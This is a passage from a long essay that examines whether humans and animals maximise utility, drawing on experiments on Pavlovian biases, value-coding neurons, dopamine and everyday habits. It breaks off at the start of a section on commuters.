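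Utility maximisation can explain the pigeons' behaviour only by repeating the Pavlovian explanation. A defender could say that pigeons enjoy pecking enough to give up grain for it, which would explain why they prefer the harmless key, where they get both. But Williams and Williams found that a light attracts pecks only if food sometimes follows it. The utility function would therefore have to score pecking highly only at lights that predict food, and change the score depending on how often food had recently followed the light.

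Not all pigeons behave like this. In *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) gave 12 birds 17 to 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled food. Pecking almost disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Their procedure differed slightly because the light stayed on for a fixed time after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds also differed, with some more drawn to signals and others better at planning. They adjusted their model by hand to fit each group, so this is only a possible explanation.

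### Chicks chasing a moving cup

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow alley with a food cup they had already eaten from. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If the cup was 20 cm ahead and the chick walked 5 cm towards it, the cup moved 10 cm and the gap grew to 25 cm. If the chick walked 5 cm away instead, the gap shrank to 15 cm. The chick could therefore reach its food by walking 20 cm away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual.

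Each chick had 100 trials of up to a minute over ten days. The chicks that could reach the cup by approaching it did so on well over 90 per cent of trials. Those that had to walk away succeeded on 35 per cent when only the cup moved, and on 22 per cent when the walls around them moved with it. Half the chicks in that last group never managed four successes in a row, even when they started less than 8 cm from the food. When Hershberger turned the motor off, they all did well.

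One chick in the hardest condition found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped until it was opposite a piece of glitter tape that hung above the cup, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. It still had the reaction but had learned to avoid the sight that set it off.

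*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* and other later papers treat the chasing as a Pavlovian pull towards food. Hershberger thought a chick works more like a thermostat. It selects something to get closer to, and its legs automatically reduce the gap. Moving the cup twice as far is like wiring a thermostat backwards, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm. On either explanation, the chick doesn't compare the results of walking forwards and walking back. The experiment is weaker evidence about what older animals can do, because these chicks had hardly walked before and may have been too inexperienced to learn such a strange rule.

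### Holding still for a reward

In 2012, Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues published results from a task that tests for a similar pull in people. Participants see a picture and either press a button or do nothing. For some pictures the correct response wins money, and for others it avoids a loss. Participants must learn by trial and error which pictures require a press. According to the summary in *Asymmetric coupling of action and outcome valence*, people easily learn to press for a reward and to hold still to avoid a loss, but they have more trouble holding still for a reward or pressing to avoid a loss.

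Random error can't explain this pattern, because it would make all four equally hard. Suppose that the chance of pressing is

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

where d is 1.5 if pressing is correct and −1.5 if it isn't, and b is the pull of the picture. If b is 0.5 when there is money to win and −0.5 when there is money to lose, we get the pattern in the last column.

| Correct response | Correct without the pull | Correct with the pull |
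|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 82% | 88% |
| Hold still to win | 82% | 73% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 82% | 73% |
| Hold still to avoid a loss | 82% | 88% |

The effect isn't always small. In *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning*, a 2024 study, participants were about 15 percentage points more accurate at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and about 20 points more accurate at holding still to avoid a loss than at holding still to win. Emotional cues changed the size of this bias. Still, people mostly learn what to do. In *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases*, also from 2024, participants were right 82 per cent of the time when they had to press and 69 per cent when they had to hold still. Unlike the chicks, people can usually overcome the pull, though it still shifts their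 choices.

Some of the bias may come from learning, if people learn to repeat a rewarded action more readily than they learn to repeat doing nothing. *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action* separated this effect from a general urge to act by giving people two buttons. A general urge should increase presses of both buttons, while learning should favour the rewarded one. The study found that both contributed to the bias.

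A planner new to the task could also reasonably show the bias at first, because outside the laboratory people usually have to act to get a reward, and keeping still is often a sensible response to danger. Practice should then correct that expectation. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*, 42 people trained on the task, and training had no effect on the bias. Training did reduce the bias in a version where people learned with words instead of movements.

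### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge measures how much rats like a taste by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do. He and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another, would starve with food in front of them but still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with extra dopamine ran faster to get sweets but didn't seem to like them more. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* summarises Robinson and Berridge's conclusion that changing the brain's dopamine circuits alters how much an animal wants a reward but doesn't reliably alter how much it enjoys it.

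"Wanting" here means the pull of a reward or its cue, which can differ from what a person would say she wanted after thinking about it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the pull of the reward it predicts. Toates added that the pull depends on the state of the body, so the smell of a bakery attracts us more before lunch than after.

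These results are a problem for the hedonist view that people pursue whatever they expect to enjoy most. On that view, anything that makes an animal pursue sugar harder must do so by making it expect more pleasure. But the mouse's face gives no sign that sugar has ever tasted better to it than to other mice, so the extra expectation would have to come from something other than experience. A hedonist can still claim that the mouse expects more pleasure, because nobody can ask it.

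In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that when a lever slid out of the wall, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. They found the water disgusting and kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt, which they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

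A stored-value learner would have stayed away, for the same reason that it kept pressing for the poisoned cheese. Its low score for the lever can't rise until it tastes the salt again and enjoys it. The 2020 paper *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that salt-deprived rats also work harder for salt in other experiments, even if they have never been deprived before and have had no chance to relearn its value.

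Adding the body's needs to the stored-value account can repair it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) does this with a term for how far the body is from its normal state. In a simple version, the rat remembers that the lever predicts one squirt of salt and multiplies this by salt's current value, which is −10 on a normal day and perhaps +10 when its body needs salt. This works, but the rat now has to remember what the lever predicts, not just how good or bad it was. That makes the account more like the successor representation, which lies between stored values and planning.

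Hedonists face a different problem: a rat that forecast its feelings from memory would have expected disgust, since salt had never given it anything else. They can reply that the rat was still pursuing pleasure, because salt does taste good to a rat that needs it. But the rat couldn't have learned this, so its brain must have had a way to value salt before it had ever enjoyed it. Hedonists could also say that the lever itself became pleasant, and *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) does describe cues for salt as changing from negative to positive in this state. But then the rat is responding to a present feeling, not planning for a future one.

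Running to the lever also achieved nothing, because the salt used to arrive whether or not the rat approached. The rats' reaction depended on what the salt was now worth to them, so they did well by the standard of a devaluation test. But it did not depend on what approaching the lever would bring. An animal can therefore use its knowledge of an outcome's value without using it to choose between actions.

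### Pretend violence

People can feel a similar reaction against an action they know to be harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked participants to simulate violence. Participants hammered a pipe under an actor's trouser leg as if it were his shin, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a metal replica gun in the actor's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a baby doll against a table. The experimenter explained that nobody would be hurt. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third did nonviolent actions that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

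The researchers measured how much resistance the participants' blood vessels put up to the flow of blood, which rises under stress as the vessels narrow. The average changes were:

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

If people were reacting only to the thought of a victim in pain, watching should have affected them as much as taking part. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are also averse to the action itself. Expected guilt doesn't explain the reaction well either, because the participants knew they would have nothing to feel guilty about. But they may have worried about what the actor thought of them, which would be an ordinary forecast of consequences. The evidence isn't very strong. The researchers excluded 33 of the 108 participants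 because of faulty equipment and similar problems, and the people who watched reported feeling about as bad as those who took part.

Only one participant refused to do any of the actions, so the aversion showed in people's blood vessels much more than in their choices. The aversion may matter more when people judge real harm. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that our aversion to performing an action strongly influences whether we condemn it. In another part of the 2012 study, people whose blood vessels reacted more to stressful arithmetic thought it less acceptable to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest (a correlation of −0.31 among 51 people). The correlation disappeared when the researchers used participants' yes-or-no answers.

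Cushman and colleagues suggest that people learn this aversion in childhood, because hitting someone so often goes with crying. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) treats it instead as a stored value, a low score for actions that turned out badly in the past. These explanations are hard to tell apart, since a child who hits another child both hears crying and gets into trouble. In both cases the reaction depends on what the action looks and feels like, so it can be missing even when the consequences are terrible. For example, Cushman and colleagues point out that pressing a button that releases a bomb doesn't feel like hitting anyone.

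### Fitness is not a person's utility

Most of these reactions are useful outside the laboratory. Food doesn't normally move away from a chick at twice the chick's speed, and Lesaint and colleagues remark that pecking rarely cancels a meal in nature. Reacting without thinking can also save time, for example when an animal pounces on a shadow before it can see the prey clearly. Suppose that such a reaction gains an animal 1 unit of food on 99 occasions out of 100 and loses it 10 units on the other. The animal then has a net gain of 89 units over 100 occasions, and natural selection will favour the reaction.

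Chicks that approached food left more descendants than chicks that didn't, so the behaviour looks as if someone had chosen it for its results. The chick could therefore be described as maximising a hidden utility function, fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring that an animal with its traits can expect to have. But neither the chick nor evolution calculates this. The description is another version of Friedman's "as if" argument and, like his, it fails in surroundings unlike those in which selection took place.

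Fitness is an even worse candidate for what a person really wants. A couple who use contraception so they can spend their thirties travelling are reducing their fitness, but it would be absurd to tell them they are mistaken about their own preferences. A man with high blood pressure may wish he didn't crave salt, although the craving probably helped his ancestors survive.

It is harder to say whether a person's Pavlovian reactions are errors. Muehlhauser counted them among the things that may obscure a truer utility function. That view fits the button task, where people want the money and lose some of it because they can't hold still. It fits the fake gun less well, because a woman whose stomach turns when she points it at someone's face may know that it can't hurt him and still be glad she feels that way.

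## Brain recordings: does the brain compute a utility for each option?

If the mechanism claim is true, the brain should represent what each available option is worth before it settles on one. This is hard to tell from behaviour, because a brain that never valued its options could still make the same choices. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have therefore looked for these values in the brain, often by recording single neurons in monkeys that choose between drinks. The firing of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, closely follows what a drink is worth to the monkey. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons encode value or something else that rises and falls with it.

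### What a drop of juice is worth

Researchers infer how much a monkey values apple juice from its choices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of apple juice to one drop of peppermint tea. The experimenters then increase the amount of tea. The monkey still chooses the juice over two drops of tea, but it chooses each about half the time when offered three drops, and it usually chooses the tea when offered four. One drop of apple juice is therefore worth about three drops of tea to this monkey.

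Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, fit a curve to such choices. If we leave out a term for the order of the offers, the probability that the monkey takes the tea is

P(tea) = Φ(η × log(q / ρ))

Here q is the number of drops of tea on offer for each drop of juice, ρ is the number at which the monkey is indifferent, and η measures how consistently it chooses. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If ρ is 3 and η is 4, the monkey takes the tea 5 per cent of the time when q is 2, half the time when q is 3, and 88 per cent of the time when q is 4.

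Once researchers know ρ, they can put both drinks on one scale and compare it with a neuron's firing.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Amount | Value in drops of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 juice or 2 tea | Juice | 1 drop | 3 |
| 1 juice or 4 tea | Tea | 4 drops | 4 |
| 2 juice or 3 tea | Juice | 2 drops | 6 |
| 1 juice or 6 tea | Tea | 6 drops | 6 |

In the last two rows, the monkey gets different drinks, and three times as much liquid in one row as in the other. A neuron that tracks the value of the chosen drink should still fire equally in both rows, while one that tracks the amount of liquid should fire at different rates.

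*Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported neurons whose activity follows value in monkeys choosing between drinks. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) describes them as representing the value of different goods on a common scale. Researchers have since sorted such neurons into three groups: those that follow the value of one of the drinks on offer, those that follow the value of the drink the monkey chooses, and those that show only which drink it chooses. We would expect to find these signals at the start and end of a comparison between values.

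Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007) reported that the value the neurons encoded for a drink also seemed to stay the same whatever the alternative was. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond equally to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If each option's value stays the same, choices based on those values can't run in a circle.

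Brain scans of people give similar results. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions whether people have a common scale of value, activity in the same part of the brain reflects the value of money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. In one experiment, that activity tracked how much money people would give up to look at an attractive face.

### Changing choices with an electric current

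A neuron's activity could track an option's value without affecting the choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without driving the wheels. To test whether these neurons affect choices, researchers have to change their activity. This is difficult because neurons that support different options sit next to one another, so a current excites both. Ballesta and his colleagues got round this problem in experiments published in 2020, as he explained in an interview with Washington University in St. Louis. In one experiment, they showed the two offers one after the other and stimulated the brain during only one of them, so the current affected only that offer.

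Their other experiment relied on these neurons adjusting to the range of values on offer. Suppose two neurons can each add up to 20 spikes a second, one for tea and one for juice. If offers of tea range from 0 to 4 units of value, each extra spike stands for 0.2 units. If offers of juice range from 0 to 10, each extra spike stands for 0.5. A current that adds 4 spikes a second to each neuron should raise the value of the tea by 0.8 and the value of the juice by 2, which would push the monkey towards the juice. Stimulation did bias the monkeys' choices, and the bias depended on the range.

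In 2022, Ballesta and colleagues used a much weaker current. In the 42 sessions where they applied it during the second offer, the monkeys chose less consistently, but the rate at which they traded one juice for the other hardly changed. In our example, if η falls from 4 to 2 and ρ stays at 3, the monkey takes two drops of tea 21 per cent of the time instead of 5, and four drops 72 per cent instead of 88. In another 49 sessions, the same current during the first offer did not make the monkeys' choices less consistent. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison of values but did not change the values themselves.

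But we would expect the same result if the brain compares two drinks directly, without valuing each one first, because it can't compare them until it has seen both. The bias that depended on the range is better evidence that the brain values each drink, since the researchers' account of how the neurons encode value predicts it.

Experiments on rodents have produced conflicting results about how much the orbitofrontal cortex matters. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of it, the mice's choices between juices became erratic. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no such effect in rats, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) found that rats needed the area. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal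 cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need it for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task or situation, which animals can use to predict many things, including value.

Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that this circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, and probably helps people decide whom to marry. These claims go far beyond what experiments on monkeys choosing between juices can show.

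### Hayden and Niv's objection

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* that the brain may not normally compute values. By value they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such a number when they need one. But a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out a value for either.

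They point out that many other things vary with value. An animal pays more attention to a better drink, for example, and moves faster to get it. A neuron may also respond to which drink it is, regardless of its value. If an experiment uses three drinks and each neuron responds to them in its own way, some neurons will by chance fire most for the best drink and least for the worst, and others will do the opposite. Researchers find both kinds, along with a majority of neurons that show no relation to value.

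According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), neurons in this area respond less to a smell that predicts a juice after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A neuron that only identified the juice shouldn't change its response, although one that reflected attention might.

Hayden and Niv also doubt that the numbers are absolute. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported in 1999 that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues likewise found that when a second option appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). We can use a signal like this to learn which option the monkey prefers, but we could already learn that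 from its choices.

Someone who thinks these neurons encode value can reply that they are only adjusting to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when researchers changed the range, so some other part of the circuit must correct for the adjustment. The reply is reasonable because neurons that rescale their responses can still encode absolute values if the brain tracks the rescaling. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to suppose that the neurons encode a preference between the options.

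In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis showed that a computer could tell from the activity of monkeys' neurons which of four amounts of juice was on offer. It could have done this even if the neurons only had a separate label for each amount, without encoding how much each was worth. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, which as far as they knew nobody had tried. If the neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even the first time the monkey sees them together.

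### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

If the brain doesn't compute values, it needs some other way to learn good choices. Hayden and Niv suggest that it directly learns a policy, which is a set of tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations.

In one algorithm of this kind, the learner estimates how well a situation usually turns out. The tendency to repeat an action grows when the result is better than this estimate and shrinks when it is worse. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the learner's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as it can, but we couldn't recover its utility for juice from these tendencies, because they don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third.

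Learning like this can lead people to make odd choices. In 2015, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. People then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to pick the one that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won. While learning, they had got used to choosing the first and avoiding the second.

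Contrary to what Hayden and Niv say, learning values can explain this result if a person scores each option against the average of its own pair. The better option in the losing pair then gets a positive score, and the worse option in the winning pair gets a negative one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a single scale for all options than against values of any kind.

### Shifting attention

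Decision field theory, the theory Sotala recommended on LessWrong, gives payoffs fixed values but never settles on a total for each option. In his example, each moment of attention to the first event favours action A by 700 units, and each moment on the second favours B equally. If the first event has a probability of 0.6 and attention follows the probabilities, an average moment moves the person towards A by

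0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 700 = 140

This is exactly the difference between the two expected utilities, 40 and −100, although the person never calculates either. If she stops once one action has a lead of k moments, her chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + (0.4 / 0.6)^k)

| Lead required | Chance of choosing A | Average number of moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |

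So people should choose more consistently when they take longer to decide. A researcher who recorded a person's preference as it built up would find a signal that, on average, matched the difference in expected utility between the two options. The researcher could easily conclude that the person's brain had calculated two utilities and subtracted one from the other.

Hayden and Niv count decision field theory among the theories that use subjective value, because it still needs values for the payoffs. It is therefore a better alternative to the idea that each option has a fixed utility than to the idea that the brain assigns values at all.

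### Ranking against a few memories

In decision by sampling, a theory Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, a person compares an amount with a few others that she remembers or can see, and counts how many it beats. The theory therefore doesn't need values even for payoffs.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat that costs £900 a month and is 10 minutes from work, and one that costs £700 and is 40 minutes away. The rents that come to mind are £650, £750, £800, £850 and £1,000. The £700 flat is cheaper than four of them, and the £900 flat is cheaper than one. The journeys that come to mind take 5, 15, 45, 50 and 60 minutes. The 10-minute journey is shorter than four of them, and the 40-minute journey is shorter than three. In a simple version of the theory, she adds up each flat's wins, so the cheaper flat leads 7 to 5.

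Now suppose she has just had lunch with colleagues who live nearby, and she thinks of journeys of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 minutes. The 10-minute journey is shorter than all five and the 40-minute journey is longer than all five, so the flat near work wins by 6 to 4. Neither flat has changed, and she may not care any more about her time than she did before lunch, but she now has different journeys in mind.

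The theory can also explain why an extra £10 seems to matter less as sums get larger. People come across many small sums and few large ones, so going from £10 to £20 passes many remembered amounts, while going from £1,010 to £1,020 passes hardly any. An economist would see a utility function that flattens out, although the person has only counted remembered amounts.

If this is right, researchers should be able to change the shape of someone's apparent utility function by changing the amounts she sees. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris reported in 2015 that they had done so. But when Stewart and other colleagues repeated the work in 2019, they found the effect even after randomly shuffling people's answers between conditions. So the choice of questions may have produced much of the difference between the curves, and the experiments are weak evidence for the theory.

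Even if the theory is correct, an observer could fit a utility function to the woman's choices on any one morning, but to predict her choice after lunch, he would need to know what she had been reminded of.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

In the learning rules from the two-step task, an action becomes more likely because it leads to reward. Habits might also grow through repetition alone, as the experiment by Nebe and colleagues suggested. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a signal in mice that could produce this effect (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025).

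A mouse put its nose in a central port and heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which signalled whether to go to the port on its left or its right for a drop of water. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the lower front part, dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording, and hardly responded to water.

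The signal in the tail depended on how unexpected the turn was. Greenstreet and colleagues describe it as an action prediction error. If A is how strongly a sound predicts an action, then each time the mouse takes that action

error = 1 − A

A ← A + ε × error

where ε is a learning rate. If A starts at 0 and ε is 0.5, the errors on the first three turns are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The rule has no term for water, so it strengthens whatever the mouse does, whether or not it pays.

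As the rule predicts, the signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved didn't account for this. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mice had to make the same turn. Neither tripling the usual drop of water nor leaving the water out changed the signal significantly.

To test whether the signal affects learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse responded to one of the sounds. Over the session, the mouse increasingly made the turn that went with that sound. The light didn't bias the turn on the trial when it came on, so the dopamine probably affected learning rather than directly causing the turn. Mice didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the light, which suggests they found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Releasing dopamine in the same area when the mouse reached the side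 port had no effect on its choices.

Mice also learned more slowly, and never did as well, if the researchers had destroyed the dopamine supply to the tail before training. But repetition alone can't teach a mouse which way to turn. In a computer model, a learner with only the repetition rule kept choosing at random. A learner that used both repetition and reward did better than one that used reward alone. In mice, switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and a larger effect as the mice became experts. It seems that reward first teaches the mouse what to do, and repetition then makes the response more stable.

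If the woman who flicks a switch in a power cut relies on a stored value, each flick that brings no light should weaken her urge to flick. If she learns by repetition instead, each flick should maintain or strengthen the urge, and she should improve only if she starts doing something else when she enters the bathroom.

Researchers don't yet know whether habits depend on this signal. None of these experiments tested whether the mice would keep turning once they no longer wanted the water, and Greenstreet and colleagues leave the signal's role in habits to future work. They studied small groups of mice doing one task with sounds. Other researchers usually link habits with a neighbouring part of the striatum, where dopamine also responds to movement but may not follow the same rule. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, so it can't be only a record of unexpected actions.

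The experiment nevertheless makes it harder to treat dopamine as the brain's measure of utility. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, before the rats have any reason to care about them.

### What a value signal would show

If Hayden and Niv's test found that neurons respond to two small offers together as they do to one larger offer, this would be good evidence that the brain puts a value on juice, and would support part of the mechanism claim. It wouldn't show that the monkey predicts what each action leads to, because a picture could call up a value the monkey had learned earlier.

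It also wouldn't show that the values are stable. Researchers usually match a neuron's firing to choices from the same session, so the match would be just as good if the monkey's tastes changed every day. To test stability, they could work out the values of several drinks from recordings on Monday and use them to predict choices between new pairs on Friday. For example, if Monday's recordings imply that one drop of juice is worth three of tea, and one drop of tea is worth two of milk, then on Friday the monkey should be indifferent between one drop of juice and six of milk. Even if the predictions were right, the result would only cover drinks in a laboratory. A person could have stable values for drinks but no stable values for the lives she might lead as a banker or a teacher.

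A value signal is even less informative about what a person truly wants. Neurons that predict choices reflect decision utility, so in a smoker who wishes she could quit, they may signal a high value for a cigarette. If they instead signalled a higher value for a walk but she lit a cigarette, we could say that she made a mistake, or that those neurons don't encode what she values. We couldn't tell which, because we have no independent measure of value to check either her neurons or her choices against. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

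## Everyday behaviour: how much of it is habit?

Researchers have found it hard to create habits in the laboratory, so psychologists have also studied habits people already have. When researchers prompt people several times a day to describe what they are doing, the answers suggest that habit starts about two thirds of their actions. But people can only report how automatic an action feels, and an action can feel automatic even if the brain forecast its result.

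### Diaries

For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about. In the first study, 70 students did this for a day and listed one activity per chime. In the second, 209 students did it for two days and could list several.

The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, 35 per cent of activities in the first study and 43 per cent in the second were habits. In the second study, the share was 88 per cent for washing, dressing and similar activities, and 32 per cent for school work. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) gives a figure of about 45 per cent for students and people from the wider community.

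These figures measure repetition, and people can plan an activity that they repeat. A man with diabetes who measures his blood sugar at the kitchen table every morning and works out how much insulin he needs is planning, but his activity would still count as a habit. A woman's nail-biting wouldn't count if she has no usual place for it, even if she never plans it.

The students' thoughts are better evidence. During habits, they were thinking about something else 60 per cent of the time in the first study and 51 per cent in the second, compared with 29 and 36 per cent during other activities. This isn't just because habits tend to be easy, since the difference also appeared within the same activities. Watching television and driving were habits about half the time, and students' minds were elsewhere 64 per cent of the time when they did these things out of habit, compared with 46 per cent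 when they didn't.

Still, a driver thinking about an exam may be forecasting what the other cars will do without noticing it. A person can also think about what she is doing without planning it. Wood and colleagues counted a thought as being about the activity if it was related to it in any way, so if a student thought about how good the bread was while eating, they counted that as thinking about eating.

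### Starting an action and carrying it out

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia about habit more directly, sending prompts to their phones six times a day for a week. Rebar explains in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* that people reported each time what they were doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how far they were doing it automatically, and how much they had wanted to do it. Going by their answers, people started 65 per cent of their actions out of habit, carried out 88 per cent habitually, and intended 76 per cent.

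A person can plan an action and then carry it out by habit. A woman who drives to a hospital she has never visited has to plan the trip, but she changes gear without thinking. The reverse also happens. A man who swims every Tuesday may set off for the pool without deciding to, and then have to concentrate on his stroke. Exercise tended to follow this second pattern in the study. People started exercise out of habit more often than they did other kinds of action, but they were less likely to carry it out habitually.

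The 65 per cent of actions started by habit matters more for the mechanism claim than the 88 per cent carried out by habit, because even a planner who has decided to drive to the hospital has little reason to forecast the result of every gear change. The woman with the candle may likewise have had a good reason to go to the bathroom, but habit started the flick of the switch.

Habits and intentions often coincide. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) puts the overlap at 46 per cent. If this is a share of all actions, we can work out the rest:

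| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% |

This fits Rebar's statement that about one action in three was intended but not habitual.

People can say whether they remember deciding to do something, but not whether their brain made a forecast they weren't aware of, so the 65 per cent may include some planned actions. It may also leave out some habits, because people asked to explain what they are doing can easily imagine that they decided to do it. An action can also come to feel more automatic without getting harder to stop, as in the Amsterdam snack experiment. To find out whether an everyday action depends on its outcome, researchers have to change the outcome and watch what people do.

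### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave each of 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour old or a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. They weighed the boxes before and after the trailers, then asked people how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of it when it was stale, by an estimated 30 per cent of the box. Those who often ate popcorn there ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or stale, even though they didn't like stale popcorn any more than the others did. They may have eaten slightly less when it was stale, by an estimated 10 per cent of the box, but this difference could have been due to chance.

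Another 60 people ate the popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. There, even people who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate less stale popcorn than fresh, with a difference of about 23 per cent of the box.

In a second experiment, 89 people at the cinema had to hold the box by a handle, which left only one hand free for eating. As in the first experiment, frequent popcorn eaters who used their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who had to use their other hand ate less of the stale popcorn, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

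A defender of utility maximisation could say that eating with the hand people don't usually use takes more effort. If a mouthful of fresh popcorn is worth 3 units, a stale one is worth 1, and the effort subtracts 0.5 with the usual hand and 2 with the other, a person should eat both kinds with her usual hand but only fresh popcorn with the other. This could explain the second experiment, but not the meeting-room result, because people there could use whichever hand they liked. The defender could add that popcorn is part of a trip to the cinema, which would explain why people eat more of it there, but not why frequent eaters should stop caring how it tastes.

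Habit is a simpler explanation of both experiments, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The groups were small, and the researchers measured habit with a single question. They also couldn't assign people to have a popcorn habit, so the frequent eaters may have differed from the others in some other way.

### Swapped key covers

In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) created a new habit at people's front doors. Participants put a coloured cover on their door key and carried a dummy key with a different-coloured cover. After three or six weeks, they swapped the covers. For the next four days, they filled in a short diary on a handheld computer each time they came home.

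The 38 people in the main analysis reported that choosing the key took more time and effort after the swap, and that they made more mistakes, such as reaching for the dummy key or putting it in the lock. Choosing the key also took more effort than it had in the first four days of the study, when the colours were new as well. This suggests that the old response was interfering, and that people hadn't just forgotten which colour was now correct.

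These mistakes illustrate the latent-preference claim well. Someone who puts a dummy key in her front door clearly wants to get inside, not to use the dummy key. But the researchers relied on people's written reports of their own mistakes. People who reported more difficulty with the keys did no worse than others on a laboratory test of slips of action, so the experiment doesn't show that some people are generally more prone to habit.

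### Commuters after a strike

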